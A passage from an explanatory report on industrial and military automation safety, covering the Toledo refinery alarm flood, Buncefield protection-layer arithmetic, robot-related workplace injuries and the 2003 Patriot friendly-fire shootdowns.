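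*Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes what happened next. The water disturbed equipment downstream, and pressure-relief valves opened. One of them shook the pipework so violently that a small drain pipe broke off the next morning and released naphtha, which did not ignite. Operators shut down the unit that normally processed the naphtha but kept the main crude oil tower running, although it was unstable for most of the day. At an afternoon meeting, managers and engineers considered shutting the tower down or cutting off its feed, but decided to do neither for the time being. One of them drafted an email summarising the discussion but did not send it.

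Shortly before 5 p.m., an operator on the new shift cut off all the light crude oil to the tower, to reduce the naphtha coming out. The sudden change upset the tower again. Within five minutes the level in the separating drum rose from 47 to 89 per cent. At 5:41 p.m. an operator relieved it by opening a valve to a gas plant that was supposed to be out of use. Naphtha filled a tower there, overflowed through a bypass line and ran into a second drum, which normally held only fuel gas for the refinery's furnaces.

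The high-level alarm on the fuel gas drum went off at 6:10 p.m. About six minutes later the control room radioed workers outside to check the drum, then told them to drain it as fast as they could. The refinery had no instructions for dealing with a high liquid level in the drum. Two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey, one an operator and the other a trainee, kept draining it after their colleagues went to check another vessel. They opened extra valves and removed a cover plate, letting naphtha run onto the ground.

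A gas detector beside the drum registered a flammable concentration at 6:39 p.m. Its horn sounded outside, but a configuration error had disabled its alarm in the control room. The vapour ignited at 6:46 p.m., probably at a nearby furnace, and both brothers died of their burns. At 7:04 p.m. an operator realised where the naphtha was coming from and closed the valve. The CSB put the property damage, including loss of use, at about $597 million.

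### 3,712 alarms in twelve hours

Between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m. the control system recorded 3,712 alarms, an average of about 52 every ten minutes. Several industry guides set the limit for one operator at about ten every ten minutes. Anything above that is an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than a person can deal with them. *Alarm management by numbers*, a guide from the control-system maker Emerson, gives a typical target of one or two every ten minutes in routine operation.

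EEMUA, an association of industrial plant owners, has a separate scale for alarm rates after a major upset. Its guide, which the CSB cites, describes 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes as "hard to cope with" and warns that above 100 the operator will very likely stop using the alarm system. On the evening shift at Toledo, before the fire, the number of alarms in each ten-minute period ranged from 24 to 281.

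The refinery's usual way of measuring alarms could miss such a day. The International Society of Automation's standard recommends that a system be in flood for less than about 1 per cent of the time, measured over at least 30 days. The CSB notes that this is about seven hours a month, so one operator could be overwhelmed for most of a shift while the plant still met its target. In January 2022 the same console had averaged about five alarms an hour. The CSB asked for limits on individual floods, and according to the CSB's *Status Change Summary*, the refinery's new owner now tracks consoles that exceed a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

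Six repeating alarms accounted for nearly half of the 765 that sounded in the last 75 minutes before the fire. The most frequent, which went off 22 times in a single minute, signalled high flow from the gas plant to the fuel gas drum. The naphtha was taking this path, but the CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on the alarm. An operator had also "shelved", or temporarily hidden, the two high-level alarms on the overflowing tower. Shelving is meant to reduce the number of alarms operators see, but these two could have helped them locate the source of the naphtha.

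The CSB concluded that the alarm flood contributed to the accident by distracting the operators and delaying their response. It thought that less overloaded operators might have found the source and closed the valve in time. That is plausible, but the flood's effect is hard to separate from the other failures. The flood was partly caused by the refinery's instability since morning, and the CSB also blamed the failure to shut down and a heavy reliance on people to prevent overflows. HPOG's *Alarm handling* describes a similar, earlier case, a 1998 disaster at an Australian gas plant where operators routinely ignored alarms, having received 300 to 400 a day and 8,500 during one incident.

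A simple interlock could have stopped the overflow without anyone having to interpret an alarm. Engineers had identified one that would close the naphtha valve when the gas plant's tower was too full, but the CSB found that a design team may have removed it in 2016. According to a project note, only a pressure-relief valve was needed. The team had not considered that naphtha might overflow into the fuel gas drum. In 2019 naphtha did overflow into the drum, and operators cut the flow before it reached the furnaces. BP's investigators recommended changes to different equipment, and the valve still had no interlock three years later.

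### Putting a number on protection

Engineers rate a protection layer by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it will not work when needed. A layer with a PFD of 0.1 fails one time in ten, so it cuts the frequency of accidents by a factor of ten. Two international standards, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and IEC 61511 for the process industries, group automatic safety functions into safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that are needed only rarely, the bands are:

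| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

A protection layer can include a person who responds to an alarm. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, classes such a layer as "low integrity" if it reduces risk by a factor of ten or less. A company that claims a larger reduction has to manage the alarm, the operator and the valve together as a safety system under IEC 61511.

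The PFD of a simple device depends on how often it breaks and how often someone tests it. Suppose that a switch develops a hidden fault λ times a year on average, and that technicians test it every T years. A fault will stay hidden for about half the interval between tests, so

PFD ≈ λ·T/2.

A switch that fails on average once in 50 years (λ = 0.02) has a PFD of about 0.01 if it is tested every year and 0.05 if it is tested every five years. The formula holds only if each test finds any fault and leaves the switch working. At Buncefield the test could disable the switch, so testing it more often would not have made it safer.

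Engineers use layer of protection analysis to estimate how often an accident will happen. They multiply the frequency of the event that could cause it by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of each layer that could stop it. If filling a tank goes wrong once a year and two layers each have a PFD of 0.1, an overflow should happen 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 times a year, or once a century. This multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent, meaning that one layer's failure doesn't make another's more likely.

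Poor maintenance is a common reason why they are not. Imagine ten depots, each with two layers of protection. Nine look after their equipment well, and each layer there fails one time in twenty. The tenth neglects its equipment, and each layer fails 55 times in a hundred. Averaged over all ten depots, a layer still fails one time in ten:

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.1.

The chance that both layers fail together is

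0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² ≈ 0.033.

Overall, both layers fail together about one time in thirty, over three times the one in a hundred that an engineer would get by multiplying the two layers' average failure rates. Almost all the double failures happen at the neglected depot, where both layers fail together 30 per cent of the time. If neglect caused every failure and always disabled both layers at once, they would fail together one time in ten, and the second layer would add no protection.

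### The numbers at Buncefield

Tank 912 appeared to have four defences, counting its three alarms and the high-level switch. If each had a 0.1 probability of failure on demand and they failed independently, all four would fail together only one time in 10,000. But the alarms shared one gauge, and the trouble began when that gauge stuck. That left only the switch, with a one-in-ten chance of failure, or certain failure if the lever was down. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Consider robust tank overfill prevention* (2014) illustrates the same point with API 2350, an American tank standard. A single fault can defeat an alarm that shares the gauge, whereas a separate alarm protects the tank unless both devices fail.

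The switch and the gauge depended on the same people, although the switch had its own sensor and would have looked independent on a wiring diagram. Motherwell had installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the same managers failed to keep track of faults in either. The gauge was unreliable and the switch was often inoperable, and the regulators noticed that each fault made staff depend more on the other device. Checking for independence therefore means asking who installs, tests and repairs each device, as well as how it is wired.

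Even a working switch might not have been enough with a gauge this unreliable. A gauge that sticks once a week sticks about 50 times a year. If one in ten of those failures would otherwise lead to an overflow (an assumption for illustration), the switch would have to prevent about five overflows a year. With a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1, it would fail to prevent one about every two years.

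After the accident, the official investigation board called for high-integrity systems to prevent overfilling. The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* includes guidance on automatic overfill protection and applying layer of protection analysis to tanks. HSE also funded *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* to look for good practice and weaknesses in how fuel companies did these calculations.

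### Why not go back to manual control?

Going back to measuring the tank by hand with a tape would not have been safer at Buncefield. Workers would have had no readings between visits, and any estimate of the filling time would have been wrong as soon as the pipeline's flow increased. They would also have had to stand above a tank of petrol to take each measurement.

A well-maintained trip, a device that shuts a process down when a measurement passes a limit, is much more reliable than an alarm that depends on a person to respond. With a PFD of 0.01, a trip fails one in a hundred times it is needed, while HSE's low-integrity class for an alarm and a person starts at one failure in ten. The person is likely to do worse than that in an alarm flood. A float switch is not affected by a supervisor's 84-hour week, and it does not need the attention of an operator who already has 281 alarms to deal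 with.

Speed mattered little in either accident. The Buncefield supervisors had two and a half hours to notice the stuck gauge. At Toledo, more than an hour passed between the valve being opened and the fire. The operators were on the loop in the sense that they had time to intervene, but they could not work out what was happening. An automatic trip helps in such cases because it doesn't require anyone to diagnose the problem.

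Investigators have repeatedly concluded that protection against overfilling should not depend on operators responding to alarms. An independent panel said this after an overflow and explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and the CSB made a similar recommendation for Toledo. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *People Are a Critical Part of Safe Operations* (2023) recommends a gauge, a high-level alarm and an automatic shutoff, in addition to operators and procedures.

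Automatic trips also have drawbacks. Staff at Buncefield believed that the depot might have to pay a penalty if it slowed or stopped the pipeline, in which case every false trip would have been expensive. At Toledo, closing the naphtha valve automatically would have left the operators with an overfull drum upstream, and would probably have forced the shutdown that managers had decided against. Those consequences seem worth accepting. People are also still useful when designers have overlooked something, as the Toledo operators showed in 2019.

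### Could a learned component do the job?

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a report from the international standards bodies, covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that conventional safety functions protect, and as a tool for designing safety functions. The Yokkaichi plant, which has fixed interlocks around a learned controller, is an example of the second use. The report accepts that engineers may want to put AI inside the safety function. But Nemko's *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, a certification company's explanation of the report, notes that it offers guidance and sets no mandatory requirements.

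ISO/IEC TS 22440, a series of more formal specifications, is due to replace it. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series covers the same three uses and includes specific material on machine learning. The part containing worked examples was still a committee draft in April 2026. Engineers who want to use a neural network as a protection layer therefore have official advice on the risks, but no settled way to obtain a safety integrity level for it.

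The formula λ·T/2 suits a part that breaks at a roughly steady rate and that a technician can test, so it is hard to apply to a neural network. A network makes mistakes on particular inputs rather than wearing out, and a test that contains none of those inputs will not reveal the problem. A second network trained on the same data would add little protection, since both would tend to be wrong in the same situations. Pairing a float switch with a network that watches the tank through a camera might work better, because fog could block the camera's view without affecting the float, and a fallen lever would disable only the switch.

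## Robots in factories and warehouses: speed and injuries

The protection layers at a fuel depot guard against a liquid that rises over hours, but an industrial robot's arm can cross its workspace in about a second, which leaves a worker in its path no time to intervene. Robots also take over work that injures people. The first one in a car plant, in 1961, lifted parts out of a die casting machine. Whether using robots makes work safer depends on which injuries and which workers one counts.

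### Fences, distances and force limits

*Working Safely with Robot Workers* (Murashov, Hearl and Howard, 2016) points out that most industrial robots are unaware of their surroundings. The traditional safeguard is a fence with an interlocked gate that stops the robot when opened. Before repairs, workers should also shut off the power and lock the switch so that nobody can restart the robot while they are inside the fence.

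Other robots share their space with workers. ISO added the rules for this to its industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, in the 2025 revision. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, lists three methods. With hand guiding, a worker leads the arm. With speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops as somebody approaches. With power and force limiting, the robot may touch people but not hard enough to injure them. The limits have to be stricter where the arm could clamp a hand against something, because the hand cannot move away.

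Separation monitoring rests on a short calculation. In simplified form, the robot must start to stop when a person is closer than

S = v·(t₁ + t₂) + u·t₁ + b + m,

where v is the person's walking speed, t₁ the time the sensors and controller need to react, t₂ the time the robot needs to stop, u the robot's speed, b its braking distance and m a margin for measurement error. Take a person walking at 1.6 metres a second, a robot moving at 2 metres a second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a stop that takes 0.4 seconds and 0.4 metres, and a margin of 0.2 metres. The distance comes to 1.6 metres. At half the speed and with the same brakes, the robot stops in 0.2 seconds and 0.1 metres, and the distance shrinks to about 0.9 metres. A faster robot therefore needs more empty floor around it.

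Of these methods, only separation monitoring has to detect people from a distance. A gate switch needs no perception software, and force limiting relies on the robot's design and on sensing contact. Separation monitoring can use a laser scanner that stops the robot for anything in the zone, whether a person or a pallet. Software that classifies camera images could let the robot keep working near the pallet, but it would not protect a person it misclassified.

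ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of the standard, treats the robot as "an incomplete machine" because much of the danger depends on what it holds and where it stands. Even an arm that moves gently is dangerous if its gripper holds a knife. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, most of the major improvements of 2025 are in the second part, which now explicitly covers the whole application and the robot's cell.

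### Deaths during maintenance

Fences around robots protect workers well until something jams. In *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the federal census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", read the descriptions and confirmed 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, the robot hit or caught the worker while moving under its own power. At least 24 happened during maintenance. Seventeen of those descriptions included the task, and in 12 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

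Earlier investigations show how this happens. One worker was on top of a robot looking for tools when the moulding machine it served started its next cycle. Another was pulling debris from a laser-guided forklift when the vehicle restarted and crushed him. Workers go inside the fence to do maintenance, and some tasks, such as checking a sensor, are easier with the power on.

Descriptions of 16 of the 22 deaths from 2005 onwards mention maintenance, compared with 8 of the 19 before. The later descriptions are more detailed, so the increase may only reflect better records. The number of deaths hardly changed from one five-year period to the next, while annual robot installations worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot has probably fallen, but Layne had no figures for how many hours Americans spent near robots, and thinks the keyword search missed some deaths.

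Injuries are more common than deaths and less well described. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders et al., 2024) identified 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that US employers filed between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mostly amputating fingers or breaking bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly breaking legs and feet.

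The largest set of records comes from Ohio's workers' compensation system. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims, 85 per cent of which involved no more than a week off work. Claims fell by 51 per cent over the two decades. The researchers suggest that new safety standards helped, which is possible, but they didn't know how many robots there were or how many people worked beside them. About a fifth of the claims came from overexertion, including repeatedly loading and unloading parts, which can injure a worker without any contact with the robot.

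### The worker taken for a box

On 7 November 2023, a robot at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, pressed a man against a conveyor belt and crushed his face and chest. He worked for a company that installs industrial robots and had come to check the machine's sensor. The robot lifted boxes of bell peppers onto pallets, and police said it had apparently identified him as a box, according to a Yonhap report in the Korea Times (2023).

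CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023) reports that the head of investigations at the local police station said the robot "wasn't an advanced, artificial intelligence-powered robot", only a machine that moves boxes to pallets. Although the earlier account suggests an AI that confused two categories, a machine this simple probably has no category for people. Its sensor triggers the grip, and the fence and power switch are meant to keep people away.

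Kim reports in *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* that police told the Associated Press early evidence pointed to human error more than to a fault in the machine. They were still investigating whether the robot was defective or badly designed. "Human error" explains little here, because a technician may need the robot switched on to test a sensor, and whether that is safe depends on the design of the robot's work cell. Earlier that year a robot at a car parts factory in Gunsan had seriously injured another worker who was examining it.

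### Fewer injuries where robots spread

Accident records cannot count the injuries that robots prevented. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) instead compared American commuting zones, the areas within which people live and work, with different levels of exposure to industrial robots. Such exposure measures usually combine the growth of robots in each industry with that industry's share of local jobs. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, roughly the gap between an average area and a fairly robot-heavy one, was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers.

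In a 2020 version of the paper, Gihleb and colleagues estimated the reduction at 16 per cent overall and 28 per cent in manufacturing, with no effect in sectors with few robots. This makes it more believable that robots caused the drop, because a general improvement in safety should have appeared in those sectors too.

In Germany, researchers followed the same people over time. As their exposure to robots rose, the physical intensity of their jobs fell by 4 per cent and disability by 5 per cent, with no significant change in mental health or job satisfaction. American areas with more robots had more drug- or alcohol-related deaths and more mental health problems. The American figures cover everyone in an area, including people out of work, whereas an injury rate per 100 workers leaves out anyone who lost a job to a robot. Factories may have become safer for the workers who stayed, while some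 of the harm shifted to people who no longer worked there.

### More strains in robotic warehouses

At Amazon's robotic warehouses, robots carry shelves to workers, who stand at a station and pick out the items. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, found 40 per cent fewer severe injuries at robotic warehouses but 77 per cent more non-severe ones. Severe injuries are those that make people miss work, such as broken bones. Non-severe ones, mostly sprains, strains and repetitive motion problems, may put a worker on light duty without causing missed work.

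The data covered more than 140 Amazon warehouses in the United States from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. An earlier working paper by Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood (2023) used a triple-difference design, which compares changes between groups instead of raw totals. This removes many fixed differences between warehouses. It cannot remove all of them, because Amazon did not assign robots to warehouses at random.

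Whether robots increase total injuries depends on what share of injuries were severe before. If a traditional warehouse has A severe and B non-severe injuries a year, robots change the total by −0.4·A + 0.77·B. The total falls only if severe injuries were almost twice as common as non-severe ones. A warehouse with 40 of each would go from 80 injuries to about 95, with 16 fewer severe injuries and about 31 more non-severe ones. Many workers would accept that change, though a non-severe injury such as a strained back can last longer than a severe one such as a broken wrist.

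Counting rules also help explain a public dispute over injuries at Amazon's warehouses. Reveal, an investigative news outlet, found serious injuries 50 per cent more common at the robotic warehouses between 2016 and 2019, as Engadget reported. Amazon objects to critics who call an injury "serious" on the basis of the DART rate, which includes restricted duty and job transfers as well as days away. If Reveal's figure combines severe and non-severe injuries in this way, it could rise while severe injuries fell. For the increase to reach 50 per cent, however, non-severe injuries would have had to outnumber severe ones by more than three to one at the start, so other differences between the warehouses may have contributed. Amazon reported that incident rates in 2022 were 15 and 18 per cent lower at its robotic sites on two measures, according to Retail Brew's *Amazon says new robots will improve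 safety. Critics aren’t so sure* (2023).

### How a robot sets the pace

Burtch and his co-authors attribute at least part of the rise in less serious injuries to faster work. Reveal's investigation, summarised by Carrier Management (2020), found that Amazon expected workers to pick and scan about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and as many as 400 in robotic ones. At 100 an hour, each item takes 36 seconds. If walking and searching take 27 of those seconds, a robot that brings the shelf to the worker leaves 9 seconds of reaching, gripping and scanning, and the worker can pick 400 items an hour. The walking was tiring, but it also rested the arms and back between items.

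Project Elderwand, an internal Amazon study in 2021, estimated that workers could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift before their risk of lower-back injury increased, according to The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, which drew on a Senate committee's report. At one movement per item, a worker picking 400 items an hour would pass that number in less than five hours. The team proposed more breaks. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Ignored Its Own Worker Safety Studies, Senate Report Says* (2024) reports that Amazon tried them in a small pilot and rejected the findings, and that a spokeswoman called the proposed solutions ineffective.

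In its reply to the Senate report, Amazon argued that injuries would have risen along with its productivity if speed caused them. A company-wide trend is a weak test, because better equipment or training elsewhere could hide harm at the robotic stations. Comparing busy and quiet periods is a better test. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) explains that lesser injuries rose around Prime Day and the winter holidays, especially at robotic sites.

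A robot can set a worker's pace without moving quickly. *Unfulfilled* (Kowalski, 2025) surveyed 1,506 workers at 16 warehouses of one American retailer. The warehouses used robots, conveyors or hand-pulled carts for the same task. Workers at robotic stations can start and stop the machine, but they have to wait for it before their next task, and it displays their productivity as they work. Workers in robotic warehouses reported less control over their work and lower job satisfaction than those with carts. Workers in conveyor warehouses gave similar answers, so the problem is older than AI. The survey did not find that robots made the work less physically demanding than carts did. Managers choose the productivity targets, and they could use the time that robots save to give workers rest or more varied tasks.

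### What a 96 per cent success rate means

Most factory robots repeat movements that engineers programmed in advance. A learned model can instead turn camera images and an instruction into movements, so parts don't have to be in the same place every time. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced one such model, Gemini Robotics 2.5. In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success.

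This is a strong result for a robot of this kind. In DeepMind's tests, the previous model, Gemini Robotics 2, had a success rate of 92 per cent at unscrewing a light bulb but 36 per cent at screwing one in, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. A robot's success rate on one task is therefore a poor guide to its success rate on another.

If the robot attempts one part a minute for eight hours, and each attempt has a 4 per cent chance of failing, it will fail about 19 times in 480 attempts, or once every 25 minutes. The chance of a shift with no failures is 0.96⁴⁸⁰, about three in a billion. If a worker needs two minutes to fix each failure, one robot takes up 38 minutes of the worker's shift. Ten robots would take up almost six and a half hours, most of it spent close to machines that have just failed. Clearing jams and troubleshooting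 recur in the maintenance deaths Layne describes. Real failures may come in clusters, for example when the light changes or a new part arrives.

The 96 per cent success rate does not show how safe the robot is, because it only measures packing. A part put in the wrong slot and a part thrown at a worker would both count as failures, and a robot that packed correctly but hit someone's hand could still score a success. The figure also does not correspond to a safety integrity level, which applies to protective devices. It takes far more testing to show that accidents are rare. To show with 95 per cent confidence that harmful contact happens less than once in 100,000 attempts, engineers would need about 300,000 attempts without any, which would take 625 eight-hour shifts at one attempt a minute.

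Engineers can avoid much of this problem by putting a robot controlled by a learned model behind an ordinary fence, as the engineers at Yokkaichi put fixed limits around their controller. If the model itself decided when to stop for a person, it could need independent assessment under the EU's Machinery Regulation. But humanoids are appealing largely because they can work without a fence in places built for people. The simplest safeguard, a safety device that cuts the power, is also less reliable on a two-legged robot, because the robot may fall on someone when it loses power.

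## Patriot missiles and allied aircraft in 2003

A factory robot that cannot tell a person from a pallet can stop, but an air defence crew has no equally safe choice, because a missile they don't fire at may kill the people they are protecting. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot crews fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. They also destroyed two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew.

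### How a battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control van for the crew. The radar scans the sky, and software tracks each object and classifies it, largely by how it flies. In 2003 the crews were mainly watching for tactical ballistic missiles, which climb under power and then fall in an arc towards a target on the ground. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a battery's radar signals. They had no orders to shoot at aircraft.

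In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked with air defence systems for over 35 years, describes what happens after the software has labelled a track. The crew adds information the radar cannot supply, such as reports from battalion headquarters, then applies the rules of engagement and decides whether to fire. In semi-automatic mode, nothing launches until an operator authorises it, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator is on the loop at best. In either mode, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

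Hawley's main complaint about the automatic mode is that it gives operators few opportunities to influence the software's reasoning, other than by stopping the shot. The Army took the logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space. The risk of hitting something harmless at that altitude would have seemed acceptable in a nuclear war, but Patriot operates lower, where there are many aircraft.

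When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. From 1988 it upgraded the system to engage short-range ballistic missiles, a task that left too little time for a person to take part in every step. During the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic to fire at Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no Patriot hit one, and the Army left the war confident in the automatic mode.

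### What silence means

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a coded reply. It has five modes, which can work together or alone. In Iraq all coalition aircraft used Mode 1, an unencrypted code. Mode 4, an encrypted query, was also available. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly.

Silence is much weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile. A friendly aircraft's transponder may have failed, or the battery may lack the right codes. Suppose that a radar tracks 1,000 friendly aircraft and one enemy, and that 2 per cent of the friendly transponders don't answer. The operator will see 20 silent friendly aircraft and one silent enemy. Patriot's software nevertheless counted silence as one of the signs of a hostile missile, since missiles never reply.

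### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet and killed both crew members instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and received no answer. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

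Those criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles available anywhere in the world. A Tornado starting its descent happened to fit them. The board thought the Army should have based the criteria on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes, so the crew had no second way to recognise the aircraft.

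The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, a fault that the cockpit instruments might not show. The ground crew had checked the Mode 4 equipment before engine start, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The RAF had a procedure for returning with a failed IFF, but the crew believed theirs was working and so had no reason to use it.

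Accounts differ on how long the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire. The British board put it at about a minute, and thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, though the two figures may start from different moments. In a minute the crew could have checked with the neighbouring battery, but in ten seconds they could do little more than accept or reject the software's classification.

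American and British officials also differed in emphasis. US Central Command blamed the failed transponder and concluded that the crew had followed procedures and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British view is more useful for prevention because the coalition was making well over a thousand flights a day, so some transponders were bound to fail. A safe system would have needed another way to recognise those aircraft.

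McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, uses a method that looks beyond component failures and explains many accidents as a mismatch between what a controller believes about a situation and the situation itself. This explanation fits the case well, because the aircrew believed that their aircraft was identifying itself and the battery crew believed that a missile was approaching. Both crews had done the checks their procedures required.

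### The launchers on standby

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch, so they told batteries to keep their launchers on standby while leaving the software in automatic mode. A launcher on standby cannot fire until someone makes it ready.

On 2 April the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first launcher to become available fired.

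The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type of Patriot missile that uses its own seeker on the final approach and destroys its target by colliding with it. The seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile. The collision killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004).

Official accounts say Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In Hawley's fuller version, the software was tracking something that wasn't there rather than misclassifying the aircraft, which was in the wrong place. If so, even a perfect transponder might not have saved White, since the battery would have directed its query at the nonexistent target.

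The commanders' extra check failed because it controlled the launchers, while the decision to attack had already passed to the software. Someone used to semi-automatic operation would expect another decision after "ready", but in automatic mode, making the launchers ready was the last decision a person made.

An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the evidence looked clear only in hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He doubts the crews knew they had hit an aircraft.

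Misidentification can also put Patriot batteries at risk from friendly aircraft. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The board's full report is classified, and its public summary gives no further details.

### From "undisciplined automation" to the shootdowns

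In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how operators could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and his colleagues spent that summer and autumn reading the investigators' reports, interviewing people and watching crews train. In the 2007 report, Hawley traces the shootdowns to decisions that designers and commanders made years earlier.

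The chain starts with what he calls "undisciplined automation". Designers automated functions, and the Army adopted them, without working out how this would affect the people involved. Operators had to deal with whatever the system could not handle, but nobody established what those tasks were or whether a person could do them. Twenty years earlier, Bainbridge had described process plant operators being left with a similarly arbitrary set of tasks.

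The Army also failed to act on faults it knew about. A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Later upgrades did not fully fix this problem, and training and tactics did not take it into account. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but never tested whether they could.

Patriot's apparent success in 1991 encouraged a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Training consisted largely of set drills, and crews who were good at the drills considered themselves ready for combat. Personnel rules often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions at the battery and the battalion. Crews were therefore likely to follow the system's recommendation when an unusual track appeared. Hawley calls this automation bias, but warns against blaming the operators for a habit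 the organisation had taught them.

Hawley has a stake in this explanation, because he had warned the Army about this kind of reliance on automation in an unpublished 1992 paper. An Army investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. His account also reconstructs only two incidents, without a comparison group of better-trained crews facing the same tracks, so he cannot say how often such crews would have held their fire.

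Other investigators reached much of the same explanation. The British board listed crew training among the causes and found that it had focused on generic threats and taught too little about spotting false alarms. The Defense Science Board said that Patriot was a largely automatic system built for heavy missile attacks, and that operators had learned to trust its software. It also identified two problems that better training would not have solved. Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Batteries also could not reliably share tracks with radar aircraft or the Navy's Aegis warships, which left Patriot crews largely on their own.

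### Two errors in 41,000 flights

The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days. If two ended in a wrong engagement, then

1 − 2/41,000 ≈ 99.995 per cent

did not. A manufacturer could fairly advertise a system that leaves friendly aircraft alone 99.995 per cent of the time. But Patriot units made only eleven engagements, nine of them against real missiles, so the share that hit friends was

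2/(9 + 2) ≈ 18 per cent.

Both percentages count the same two errors, but the first is a share of all friendly flights and the second is a share of all the times a battery fired. A crew about to fire needs the second, because it measures how likely the target is to be friendly. The second is much higher because there were few real missiles. With 200 missiles instead of nine, the same two errors would have made up about 1 per cent of engagements.

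To get the share down to 1 per cent with only nine missiles, the system could have made no more than one error in about 450,000 flights, a rate 22 times lower than its actual one. It is hard to compensate for such a low base rate by improving the classifier alone, so independent evidence, such as a flight plan or another radar's track, is very valuable.

The calculation is a simplification, because many sorties never went near a Patriot battery, while several batteries may have tracked other sorties repeatedly. The Defense Science Board estimated that the region's batteries, about 60 in all, had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so the error rate per observation was far lower than one in 20,500. The phantom track also does not fit this measure well, because it did not begin as an observation of the F/A-18.

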